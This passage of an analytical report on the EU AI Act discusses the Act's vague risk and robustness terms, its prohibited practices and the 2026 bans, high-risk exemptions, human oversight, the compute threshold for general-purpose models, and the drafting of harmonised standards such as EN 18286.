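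Fraser and Bello y Villarino reply that risk reduction has to stop somewhere even under the strictest wording. Certifiers of medical devices accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer has done everything possible, and "state of the art" seems to mean little more than current good practice in industry. For AI, this could give the largest companies great influence. In 2023, to compete with OpenAI, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to accept. To stop such commercial decisions from setting the level for everyone, Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators to issue guidance and affected groups to take part. They also suggest ALARP as a compromise, because it permits cost arguments but puts safety first.

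The medical-device episode supports the view that banning cost arguments mainly hides them. An authority can challenge a provider's calculation only if it appears in the risk file. But even when a provider has done everything it reasonably can, the remaining risk might be unacceptable. For example, the best feasible triage system might still be too dangerous to sell if it missed one heart attack in five. That could depend on whether nurses miss more or fewer, and Article 9 does not specify whether to make that comparison. JTC 21 is working on a risk management standard for AI, and StandICT.eu, a European project that supports standardisation, describes defining the acceptable residual risk as a key task in managing risks.

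### What counts as robust?

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring these qualities.

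*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the Act's robustness requirement leaves open. Researchers broadly agree that a robust system performs steadily when conditions change. A technical report adopted by the EU's standards bodies describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system can do. To test a system for robustness, the provider has to decide which aspect of performance should stay steady and under which changes.

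For a filter that selects videos suitable for children, precision is the share of selected videos that are harmless, and recall is the share of all harmless videos that the filter selects. Parents will want high precision, even if the filter rejects many harmless videos. A shop that uses AI to spot thieves may prefer high recall and accept false alarms in order to miss as few thieves as possible. Improving one measure often worsens the other, so a provider that reports only "accuracy" may conceal the kind of error that matters most.

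The relevant disturbances vary just as much. Some are deliberate, such as tiny alterations to an image designed to mislead the system. Others occur naturally, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or treats a different population. Deliberate attacks are a serious concern for self-driving cars but may hardly matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical imaging studies that use the same general type of neural network to detect disease but test it in different ways. In one, researchers trained a system to recognise kidney cancer in tissue samples and exposed it to six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a system on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested whether it could recognise signs of tuberculosis in American X-rays. Both teams measured how well their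 system separated positive from negative cases before and after the disturbance. But a good result in one test is little evidence of a good result in the other, because the kidney system might resist every attack and still fail in a hospital that prepares its samples differently.

After choosing a test, the provider still needs a pass mark. Suppose the score used in both studies, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, falls from 0.95 to 0.88 on foreign X-rays. Article 15 does not specify whether that is appropriate. It also does not specify what to do when its aims conflict, as they do when some training techniques make a model more accurate on ordinary images but easier to attack.

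Article 10 sets a similar requirement for the data used to train, validate and test a system. The provider must follow data management practices appropriate to the system's purpose, and the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These requirements are open-ended and have no numerical thresholds.

### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

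Some critics object to the yardstick itself. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the Commission's 2021 proposal confused trustworthy AI with AI whose risks are acceptable. Their argument, which focuses on public services, runs roughly as follows:

1. The EU wants people to trust AI because it expects that they will then use it more.
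2. To earn this trust it promises trustworthy AI, and it treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. The proposal banned systems with unacceptable risks and had providers assess high-risk systems before sale.
3. Whether a risk is acceptable is partly a question of values, but the proposal left it mainly to developers and other experts. The people affected may see it differently.
4. Trustworthiness has to be maintained over time through checks, communication and accountability. It also depends on the institutions that use a system.
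5. A system can therefore have risks that experts accept without being trustworthy, and calling it trustworthy may lead people to trust it too much.

Research on trust gives some support to this last worry. Laux and colleagues reviewed 71 publications on trust and AI in the public sector. In one Japanese experiment, more people trusted a nursing-care plan prepared with AI when told that a human was still involved in the decision. A developer could exploit this by adding a human supervisor with no real influence. However, none of the 33 empirical studies in the review had participants from the EU, so it is hard to say how Europeans would react.

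Ho and Caals reply that the Act uses acceptable risk to align AI systems with regulation and does not equate it with trustworthiness. On their reading, people are supposed to rely on a whole system of governance. Patients cannot examine a diagnostic model, just as they cannot examine a hospital's procedures, but they can have good reasons to trust an arrangement in which providers, authorities and independent experts each check part of the work. The conformity marking on a high-risk system represents those checks, and authorities supervise how providers obtain it.

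This is a good answer to the charge of confusion. The Act requires continuous risk management, and monitoring after sale, as the 2021 proposal did, so it does not treat trustworthiness as settled on the day of sale. The final text also gives affected people rights that the proposal lacked, including the right to complain to an authority. But the answer does not remove the problem of who judges, because the provider still decides first which risks other people should bear, and the preamble only recommends consulting outsiders "when relevant". If authorities rarely examine these decisions, the governance system that Ho and Caals describe gives people less reason for trust.

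### Should the terms stay open?

The best argument for open wording is that high-risk systems have such varied uses. A single robustness test would be useless for many of them, as the two imaging studies show. This is a good reason to keep such a test out of Article 15, but there could still be separate tests for kidney scans, chest X-rays and exam scoring. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards supplemented by detailed ones for particular fields, with a regularly updated collection of good methods. Gornet likewise argues that standards should focus on particular uses, because covering so many at once prevents clear requirements, in a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with JTC 21 experts, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025).

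Supporters of open terms can also argue that such terms adapt better to technical change. Article 8 requires compliance to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so the expected level of safety can rise without an amendment, whereas changing a number in the Act would require one. Legislators can act fairly quickly under pressure, as when the Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, but they could hardly do that for every new method of attacking a neural network. However, "state of the art" gives a provider little guidance if experts disagree or industry practice is poor.

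The Act's open-ended terms make it hard for providers to know in advance how much they must do to comply. Araszkiewicz and colleagues expect some providers to do more than the law requires. An outside assessor that fears losing its official status for being too lenient may demand extra work, and the provider will find it hard to refuse. Other companies may focus on arguing that their systems are not high-risk, using an exemption for systems that perform only a "narrow procedural task", itself a vague term.

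The legislators postponed the high-risk obligations partly because technical standards were late, so they evidently thought the Act's wording alone was too vague for providers to apply. The standards will help only if they are more precise than the Act, but Gornet finds that standards bodies tend to avoid difficult value choices by staying general, and so repeat much of what the ethics guidelines already said.

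The case for open terms in the Act is strong only if somebody supplies the detail before the obligations apply. Otherwise each provider has to supply its own. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. One provider of exam-scoring software might accept an error rate of 1% for pupils with a motor disability, and another might accept 5%. Both could document their choice carefully, and such pupils at neighbouring schools would face different risks of error until an authority compared the files.

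## Where the Act sets prescriptive rules

In other parts of the Act, the legislators set specific rules themselves. A provider of exam-scoring software may choose its own error threshold, but it may not sell schools a system that infers pupils' emotions from their faces, however accurate, unless the system is for medical or safety purposes. Besides such bans, the Act's prescriptive rules include a list of high-risk uses, a numerical threshold for general-purpose models, and fixed periods for keeping logs and reporting incidents. Most of these rules contain at least one phrase that still needs interpretation.

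### The prohibited practices

Article 5 now contains ten prohibitions. The 2026 amendments added two, on intimate images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that they did not change the wording of the other eight. The table below lists nine practices because the two new prohibitions share most of their conditions and appear in one row. Many of the prohibitions serve more than one of the 2019 principles, so the middle column is an interpretation.

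| Prohibited practice | Main principle | What still needs interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive techniques | Human agency | How far they must distort a decision, and which harm is "significant" |
| Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | Human agency | The same |
| Intimate images without consent; child sexual abuse material | Privacy; societal well-being | Whether a general image generator has adequate safeguards |
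| Social scoring | Fairness | When bad treatment is "unjustified or disproportionate" |
| Predicting crime from profiling or personality alone | Fairness | When a prediction rests "solely" on these |
| Untargeted scraping of facial images | Privacy | What counts as untargeted |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Human agency; privacy | What counts as a medical or safety reason |
| Biometric categorisation by sensitive traits | Non-discrimination | Relatively little, because the Act lists the traits |
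| Live biometric identification by police in public | Privacy | When use is "strictly necessary" |

The manipulation provision is worded as a ban but is really an open-ended requirement, because a company has to judge whether a technique "appreciably" impairs people's ability to decide and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban on biometric categorisation is much closer to a prescriptive rule. It covers systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The disadvantage of a closed list is that a system inferring some other sensitive trait, such as a disability, falls outside it.

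The provisions on live biometric identification, such as facial recognition on street cameras, set the most numerical limits. Police may use it only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If they don't get it, they must stop at once and delete the data. Police may use the technology only in member states that have passed a law allowing it.

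European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, campaigned with many other organisations for a complete ban, while governments wanted to keep the option for emergencies such as the search for a kidnapped child. The campaigners worried that any exception would justify installing the equipment. Their worry is reasonable, because a city that wants to search for a child within minutes must already have suitable cameras, and it then depends on courts to prevent other uses.

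Police could also get around a rule that covered only "live" identification by waiting briefly before running a search. To prevent this, the Act's definition includes "limited short delays", but it does not specify how long a short delay can be. Searching last week's recordings is not banned, although it counts as a high-risk use.

### The bans added in 2026

The two newest bans respond partly to incidents earlier in 2026, as DW reported during the negotiations. They are easy to apply to an app that its maker advertises for undressing people in photographs. They are harder to apply to general image generators, because these have many lawful uses but some users will try to make them produce such pictures.

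The European Union's amending regulation deals with this by treating providers and users differently. A provider may not sell a system intended to produce the material, or one that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly produces it without significant technical modification. A user breaks either ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so an accidental result is not a violation.

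Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The bans therefore work as prescriptive rules for the undressing app, but for a general image generator they are open-ended requirements, much like those for high-risk systems.

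The drafters also had to decide which pictures the ban on intimate images covers. It applies to realistic depictions of identifiable people, but not to cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or to edits that only change the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture. It allows realistic nudity if the person has explicitly consented, and some medical uses even if the patient cannot consent. The preamble explains these limits in a single paragraph of more than 800 words.

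### The list of high-risk uses

Annex III lists particular high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Because the list determines which systems have to meet the high-risk requirements, it serves all the principles behind those requirements.

A provider can usually find out quickly whether its product is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. But the list omits some risky uses and includes some harmless ones. For example, it covers AI that prices life and health insurance but not car insurance, and it doesn't mention companion apps for teenagers, regardless of their effects.

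To exclude harmless systems, Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by polishing the language of a letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. An example is a tool that checks whether a teacher's marks are out of line with that teacher's usual grading.
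- It performs a preparatory task, such as translating files that an official will later assess.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. Software that ranks job applicants therefore stays high-risk even if its provider calls the ranking "preparatory". A tool that only converts CVs to a common file format could qualify.

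In 2023, during the legislative negotiations, more than 100 civil society organisations called the exemption a dangerous loophole because providers would decide for themselves whether it applied. Industry groups thought that without the exemption, the list would burden makers of simple office tools for no benefit. The profiling exception addresses much of the civil society objection, since these groups worried mostly about systems that judge individuals. But it does not cover systems that influence a decision without evaluating anyone, such as one that chooses which passages of an asylum file an official reads.

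A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the sale, show it to an authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Authorities can therefore see which companies have claimed the exemption, but not which ones wrongly believe their product was never on the Act's high-risk list.

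### Time limits

Several rules that serve accountability mainly set specific time periods. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The 2026 amendments changed none of these periods, but reports about systems that the AI Office supervises now go to that office.

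An inspector can check such limits by comparing dates, but they don't always fit their purpose. Suppose a company's recruitment software rejects a woman in January, and in September she learns that it has rejected most female applicants. If the company deleted its logs after six months, evidence that could support her complaint is gone. Six months is only the minimum, and Article 19 sets no fixed period beyond it. The article requires companies to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so an authority could argue that recruitment logs should be kept longer.

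The reporting deadlines have a similar weakness. The number of days is exact, but the provider must first recognise that a serious incident has occurred. A death is usually obvious, but the definition also includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and a provider may take months to accept that its software has discriminated against anyone. A provider that does not look for discrimination may never become aware of it. The deadline therefore depends on the much vaguer duty to monitor a system after sale.

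### Two ways to require human oversight

Article 14 uses both kinds of wording for a single principle. Its general part requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. As appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware that they may be tempted to trust it too much. They must also be able to override its output and halt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (European Commission, *Article 14*).

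Article 14(5) sets a much more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason given in the preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is that an incorrect match can have considerable consequences for the person. The two checkers may work for different organisations, and one may be the person operating the system. Article 12 requires the logs to identify them, so an inspector can see whether the deployer followed the rule.

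The general part has no such test, but it covers situations that the two-person rule misses. Suppose a single caseworker approves 200 of an AI system's recommendations on welfare benefits in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. An authority could argue that nobody can oversee the system effectively at that speed, although no provision sets a minimum time. The two-person rule in Article 14(5) does not apply, because the system does not identify anyone biometrically.

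A second person may not add much either. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a trained checker wrongly confirms 10 out of 100 false matches. If two checkers make mistakes independently, both will confirm only about one of the 100, since 10% of 10% is 1%. But if 8 of the 10 errors involve lookalikes who would fool almost anyone, both checkers will confirm those 8, and the second check can remove at most 2 errors. The result is similar if both checkers defer to the confidence score on the screen.

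The rule is meant to prevent this by requiring "separate" verification by people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", but these terms bring back some of the vagueness of the general part. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a practitioner article from the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, likewise stresses that oversight depends on whether people can recognise a mistake and have the authority to act.

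EU or national lawmakers can also make a large exception to the two-person rule, dropping it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A border guard facing a long queue may have good reason to want the exception. But a false match is especially serious when it leads to an arrest or a refused asylum claim, so the exception can remove the rule where it would be most useful.

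At least the general part still applies in those cases. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, takes more than 30 pages to explain Article 14 to companies, whereas most deployers could understand the two-person rule from its one sentence. For biometric identification, combining the two seems better than using either alone, because the two-person rule sets a minimum that authorities can check, and the general part can cover cases where both checkers merely click "confirm".

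### Hard case: emotions at work

The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education is based partly on doubts about the science. According to the Act's preamble, people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, which makes such systems unreliable. Employees and pupils are also poorly placed to refuse. Outside these two settings, the Act allows emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk. Some civil society groups wanted to ban it everywhere, since the systems are no more reliable at a border than in an office.

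The ban is sometimes too broad. An employee who gives many presentations might want software that tells her how nervous she sounds. Read literally, the ban stops her employer from providing it for work even if she asks, because there is no exception for consent. The omission is probably deliberate, since employers could otherwise ask every new recruit to sign a consent form.

The ban is also under-inclusive. Under the Commission's guidelines, it covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice. It therefore does not cover software that searches employees' emails for signs of anger, which may be just as intrusive. A court could disagree with the guidelines, because the wording of the ban does not mention biometric data. That limit appears in the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system.

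The exception for medical and safety reasons is the most difficult part. A camera that warns a lorry driver who is falling asleep does not need the exception, since the preamble treats fatigue as a physical state and not an emotion. Stress is less clear. A construction company might install a system that detects stress in crane operators because stressed operators cause accidents. If a manager later uses the same data to decide on promotions, that is illegal because it serves no safety purpose, but the operators may never find out. A narrow reading of "safety" would reduce this risk but might also block a few systems that prevent accidents.

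An open-ended alternative, such as a duty to avoid unfair emotional monitoring, could in theory distinguish these cases better, but it would also let every employer argue that its own monitoring was fair. Since the benefits of reading employees' emotions are doubtful, relatively little is lost when a rule blocks some harmless uses, so this is one of the stronger cases for a crude ban.

### Hard case: the compute threshold

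Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). The threshold serves the principle of technical robustness and safety, because providers of models above it have extra duties to assess and reduce risks.

For the most common type of language model, a rough formula gives the amount of computing:

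operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Parameters are the values that a model adjusts during training, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold of 10^25. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens needs about 1.08 × 10^25 operations, which puts it above the threshold, though the two models may be almost equally capable.

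The advantage of a compute threshold is that developers plan their computing in advance, so they can predict whether a model will cross it before anyone can test what the model can do. Under Article 52, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. Testing for dangerous capabilities would measure the risk more directly, but it can only happen once there is a model to test, and experts disagree about which tests to use.

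Changes in training methods weaken the link between computing and capability. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, which it built by training V3 further in step-by-step reasoning. R1 roughly matched one of OpenAI's leading models on several mathematics and programming tests. Reasoning models also do more computing when they answer a question, and this does not count as training.

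The computing used to train a model can also be hard to count. A small model can learn from text that a larger one has written. Under the Act's preamble, the total includes the computing used to generate such synthetic data, but a developer who obtains the data from someone else may not know that figure. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on what to count and how to estimate it.

The threshold can also come to cover too many models. As chips become cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^25 operations, including for models well behind the most capable ones. Companies that object to compute thresholds say these rules penalise size instead of danger. Many safety advocates accept that compute is a poor measure of danger but want to keep a threshold as a first filter, because a developer could argue for years about whether its model is "highly capable".

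The Act allows the threshold's errors to be corrected in both directions. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission may designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, and the number of users. A model like R1 could therefore come under the stricter duties, but only after an official decision. These corrections make the threshold more defensible than a fixed boundary would be, but they also require the Commission to assess capabilities, a difficult judgement that the threshold was meant to avoid.

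### Keeping the rules up to date

Prescriptive rules need regular maintenance, and the Act offers several ways to do it.

| Method | What it can change | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | How the Commission reads a provision, but not the provision | First set on the bans: two days after they took effect |
| Delegated act | Listed details, including Annex III uses, the Article 6(3) conditions and the compute threshold | Usually three to six months of scrutiny after the Commission adopts it |
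| Review | Nothing directly, but it can lead to a proposal | Yearly for the bans and Annex III; a wider review by August 2029 |
| Full amendment | Anything | About eight months for the 2026 amendments; over three years for the original Act |

A delegated act lets the Commission change or supplement certain details of a law. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. They can also approve the act early. The Commission can use delegated acts to add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the new use is at least as risky as those already listed. Adding companion apps would probably need a full amendment. So would any change to the bans, the two-person rule or the time limits, because the Commission may not alter those provisions by delegated act.

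The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts lasts until August 2029 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), a calendar and text of the Act, lists reviews up to August 2031. A review every few years is slow for a technology in which a leading model can become ordinary within a year, but the Commission can change the compute threshold between reviews, and the Act requires it to do so when necessary.

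A full amendment can be nearly as quick as a delegated act under enough political pressure. The Commission proposed the 2026 amendments on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Legislators added the new bans during negotiations, and the bans took effect less than a year after the incidents that prompted them. But the pressure came from a public scandal and the approaching deadline for high-risk systems, and legislators are unlikely to treat an outdated log-keeping period as urgently.

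Guidelines are in theory the quickest method, but they have twice come too late to help companies prepare. The original bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission issued its draft guidelines two days later, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) reports. The guidelines for the bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 are still a draft, and the consultation runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news item.

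The guidelines on the original bans run to well over 100 pages, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) estimates that its summary alone takes 40 minutes to read. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the Court of Justice has the final say. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act, complaining that the rules were unclear and overlapping. Their complaint was hard to dismiss as mere self-interest, because even the bans needed so much explanation.

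The length of the guidelines weakens but doesn't refute the claim that prescriptive rules can be understood without guidance. Most companies do nothing close to a prohibited practice and can ignore the guidelines. An employer who wants to score the mood of staff by webcam can learn from one sentence of Article 5 that this is illegal. The guidelines are mainly for companies whose products might fall under a ban, such as the maker of the stress detector for crane operators. These companies have to rely on the Commission's interpretation until a court confirms or rejects it.

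## Harmonised standards: how they are written and what they contain

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail the Act leaves out for high-risk systems. The EU has regulated products this way for about 40 years, but AI is harder to standardise than most products, and JTC 21 is far behind schedule. By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently cited only one of the committee's standards, on quality management.

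### The New Approach

Until the 1980s, the European Community tried to write the technical details of products into its laws. Governments had to agree on them unanimously, so a law on a single type of product could take many years. In 1985 the Community switched to the New Approach. As the European Commission summarises it, laws now state only "essential requirements", and harmonised standards supply the technical details.

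Toys are a simple example. EU law requires toys for children under three to be free of small parts that a child could choke on, but it does not define "small". A harmonised standard defines it with a hollow cylinder about 32 millimetres wide. If a part fits completely inside, the toy fails. Every laboratory should get the same result, and a manufacturer can run the test before production starts.

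The AI Act follows this model, and its requirements for high-risk systems serve as the essential requirements. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* contrasts this with earlier EU laws on digital technology, such as the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 and the Digital Services Act of 2022. The model can work as well for AI as it does for toys only if someone finds tests for fairness or robustness that are as clear as the cylinder test.

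### From request to citation

The Commission starts the process with a formal request, which identifies the legal provisions that need standards and sets a deadline. It sent CEN and CENELEC a first request on AI in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. In June 2025 it replaced this with a second request, C(2025)3871, to match the final text. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the standards lists ten areas the Commission wants them to cover: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

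JTC 21 then drafts the documents in working groups, with experts appointed by the national standards bodies. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. An annex shows which clause of the standard supports which provision of the law. Bisconti and Galisai warn that if this annex is vague, companies and authorities are more likely to end up in court over what the standard covers.

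When a draft is mature, the national bodies open a public enquiry in which anyone may comment. JTC 21 works through the comments, and the national bodies then normally vote formally on the final text.

The Commission follows the drafting closely without writing any of the text. It described its role in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven officials, five of them from the AI Office, were observers in JTC 21. Observers attend meetings, explain the Act and point out problems early, but cannot vote. CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission every six months. The Ombudsman was not fully satisfied, and on 27 November 2026 called for more openness about the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

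After the standards bodies adopt a standard, the Commission assesses it. The Commission can hire outside consultants for this, but for the AI Act it relies on its own staff in the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service. If they are satisfied, the Commission cites the standard. Parliament or a member state can still formally object if it believes the standard does not fully meet the requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

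The Commission can refuse a standard but cannot rewrite it. According to its reply, it has no power to interfere in the technical content as long as the standard follows the law and the proper procedure. Refusing a finished standard would cause more delay, which is a good reason for officials to attend the experts' drafting meetings.

### The planned standards

By July 2026, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité. Some of these, such as a published standard on the competences of professional AI ethicists, have little to do with the Act's requirements. The table below lists the main documents for the areas in the Commission's request. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

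National standards bodies give some indication of how far the drafts have progressed. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft on risk management on 15 May 2026 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). A Slovenian edition of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging, is dated 1 July. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, listed a draft on computer vision (AI that analyses images) for public enquiry in March. Some drafts may have progressed further since then.

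| Subject | Document | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited, October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | National draft published, May 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | National draft published, July 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
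| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Public enquiry, March 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

The Commission requested specifications for robustness, but the table omits it because none of the main drafts on the Luxembourg list has the word in its title. JTC 21 may cover the subject in a document with a broader title. Another draft, prEN 18287, deals with measuring the environmental impact of AI, although the requirements for high-risk systems hardly mention the environment.

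### EN 18286

EN 18286, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, was the first standard for the Act to be finished. The public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18286*, 2025), and the vote on the final text closed on 11 June 2026 (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July.

The standard had no legal effect under the Act at that point, because publication by the standards bodies does not confer it. The Commission cited the standard three months later through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

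A quality management system is the set of written procedures, responsibilities and records through which a company controls its own work. Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have one and lists 13 elements that it must include. Among them are:

- a strategy for complying with the Act, including how to handle later changes to the system
- procedures for designing, developing and testing the system
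- data management
- the risk management that Article 9 requires
- monitoring after the sale and reporting of serious incidents
- an account of which managers and staff are responsible for what

EN 18286 contains requirements and guidance for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) notes that the standard is not specific to any sector and belongs to a wider suite. The suite matters because elements such as risk management need much more detail than a general quality management standard can give. Until the other standards are ready, a provider that adopts EN 18286 has to fill some of these gaps itself.

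For example, a provider of exam-scoring software has to choose an acceptable error rate for pupils with a motor disability. Its quality management system should make clear who chooses the rate, when staff test the software, who can stop a release, and what happens if a school reports a problem. An inspector can ask for the records and check whether the company followed its own procedure. But a standard for all sectors can hardly specify whether the rate should be 1% or 5%.

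### The Commission's checklist

When the Commission assesses a standard, it uses a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. According to its reply to the Ombudsman, the criteria include the following:

- The standard's requirements are consistent with EU law, and the standard does not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably.
- The wording is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
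- The tests are reproducible and show objectively whether a product meets the legal requirements.
- The requirements concern the design and properties of the product, and not the company, its competence or its resources.

The toy standard easily meets the criteria, but each one causes difficulties for AI. When the law is vague, it is hard for a standard to avoid both interpreting it and leaving room for arbitrary choices. If the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, a standard that sets a minimum of 95% arguably interprets the Act, while one that lets the provider choose the figure leaves room for an arbitrary choice. JTC 21 can reduce this problem by prescribing how to choose and justify a figure, but providers would still have some freedom.

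Tests of many AI systems are hard to reproduce because the same input can produce different outputs. Providers can often suppress this variation in a laboratory, for instance by fixing the random numbers the software uses, but such a test may not resemble normal operation. Bisconti and Galisai therefore suggest treating a test as reproducible if the measured property, such as accuracy, stays stable within known limits, even when two laboratories obtain different outputs. Laboratories would report how much their results vary and how confident they are in them.

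A calculation shows what a standard would have to specify. Suppose a laboratory tests recruitment software on 1,000 applications and finds that it sorts 92% of them correctly. If the applications are a random sample, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.7 percentage points.

If software scores 92% in a test of 500 applications, its true accuracy is probably between about 89.6% and 94.4%. In a larger test, the same score can give a narrower range, such as 90.3% to 93.7%. If the whole range has to be above 90%, the software fails the smaller test and passes the larger one. A standard that sets a pass mark without a minimum number of test cases would leave room for the kind of choice that the Commission wants to prevent.

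The Commission cited EN 18286 even though the last criterion seems to rule it out. Almost everything in a quality management standard concerns the company, including its competence and resources. The Commission probably cited it because Article 17 imposes duties on the provider. A standard can support that article only by addressing the company, so applying the criterion literally would rule out any standard for Article 17.

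That exception is sensible, but it makes EN 18286 a poor guide to how the other drafts will fare. The standards on accuracy and cybersecurity will need product tests, and the Commission may judge them more strictly. In February 2025, about a dozen officials used the same checklist to review all the drafts that existed then. They found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

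### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. ISO and IEC, the global counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, published it in 2023, and companies can hire auditors to certify that they follow it. Adopting it in Europe would have saved time. Existing agreements let European standards bodies adopt international standards in full, and the Commission says it prefers international standards where they fit.

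The Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17 because it found that the two differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system.

International management standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose recruitment software wrongly rejects some older applicants. A company that considers only its own objectives may worry mainly about lawsuits and bad publicity, and accept the risk if both seem unlikely. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if the company suffers none.

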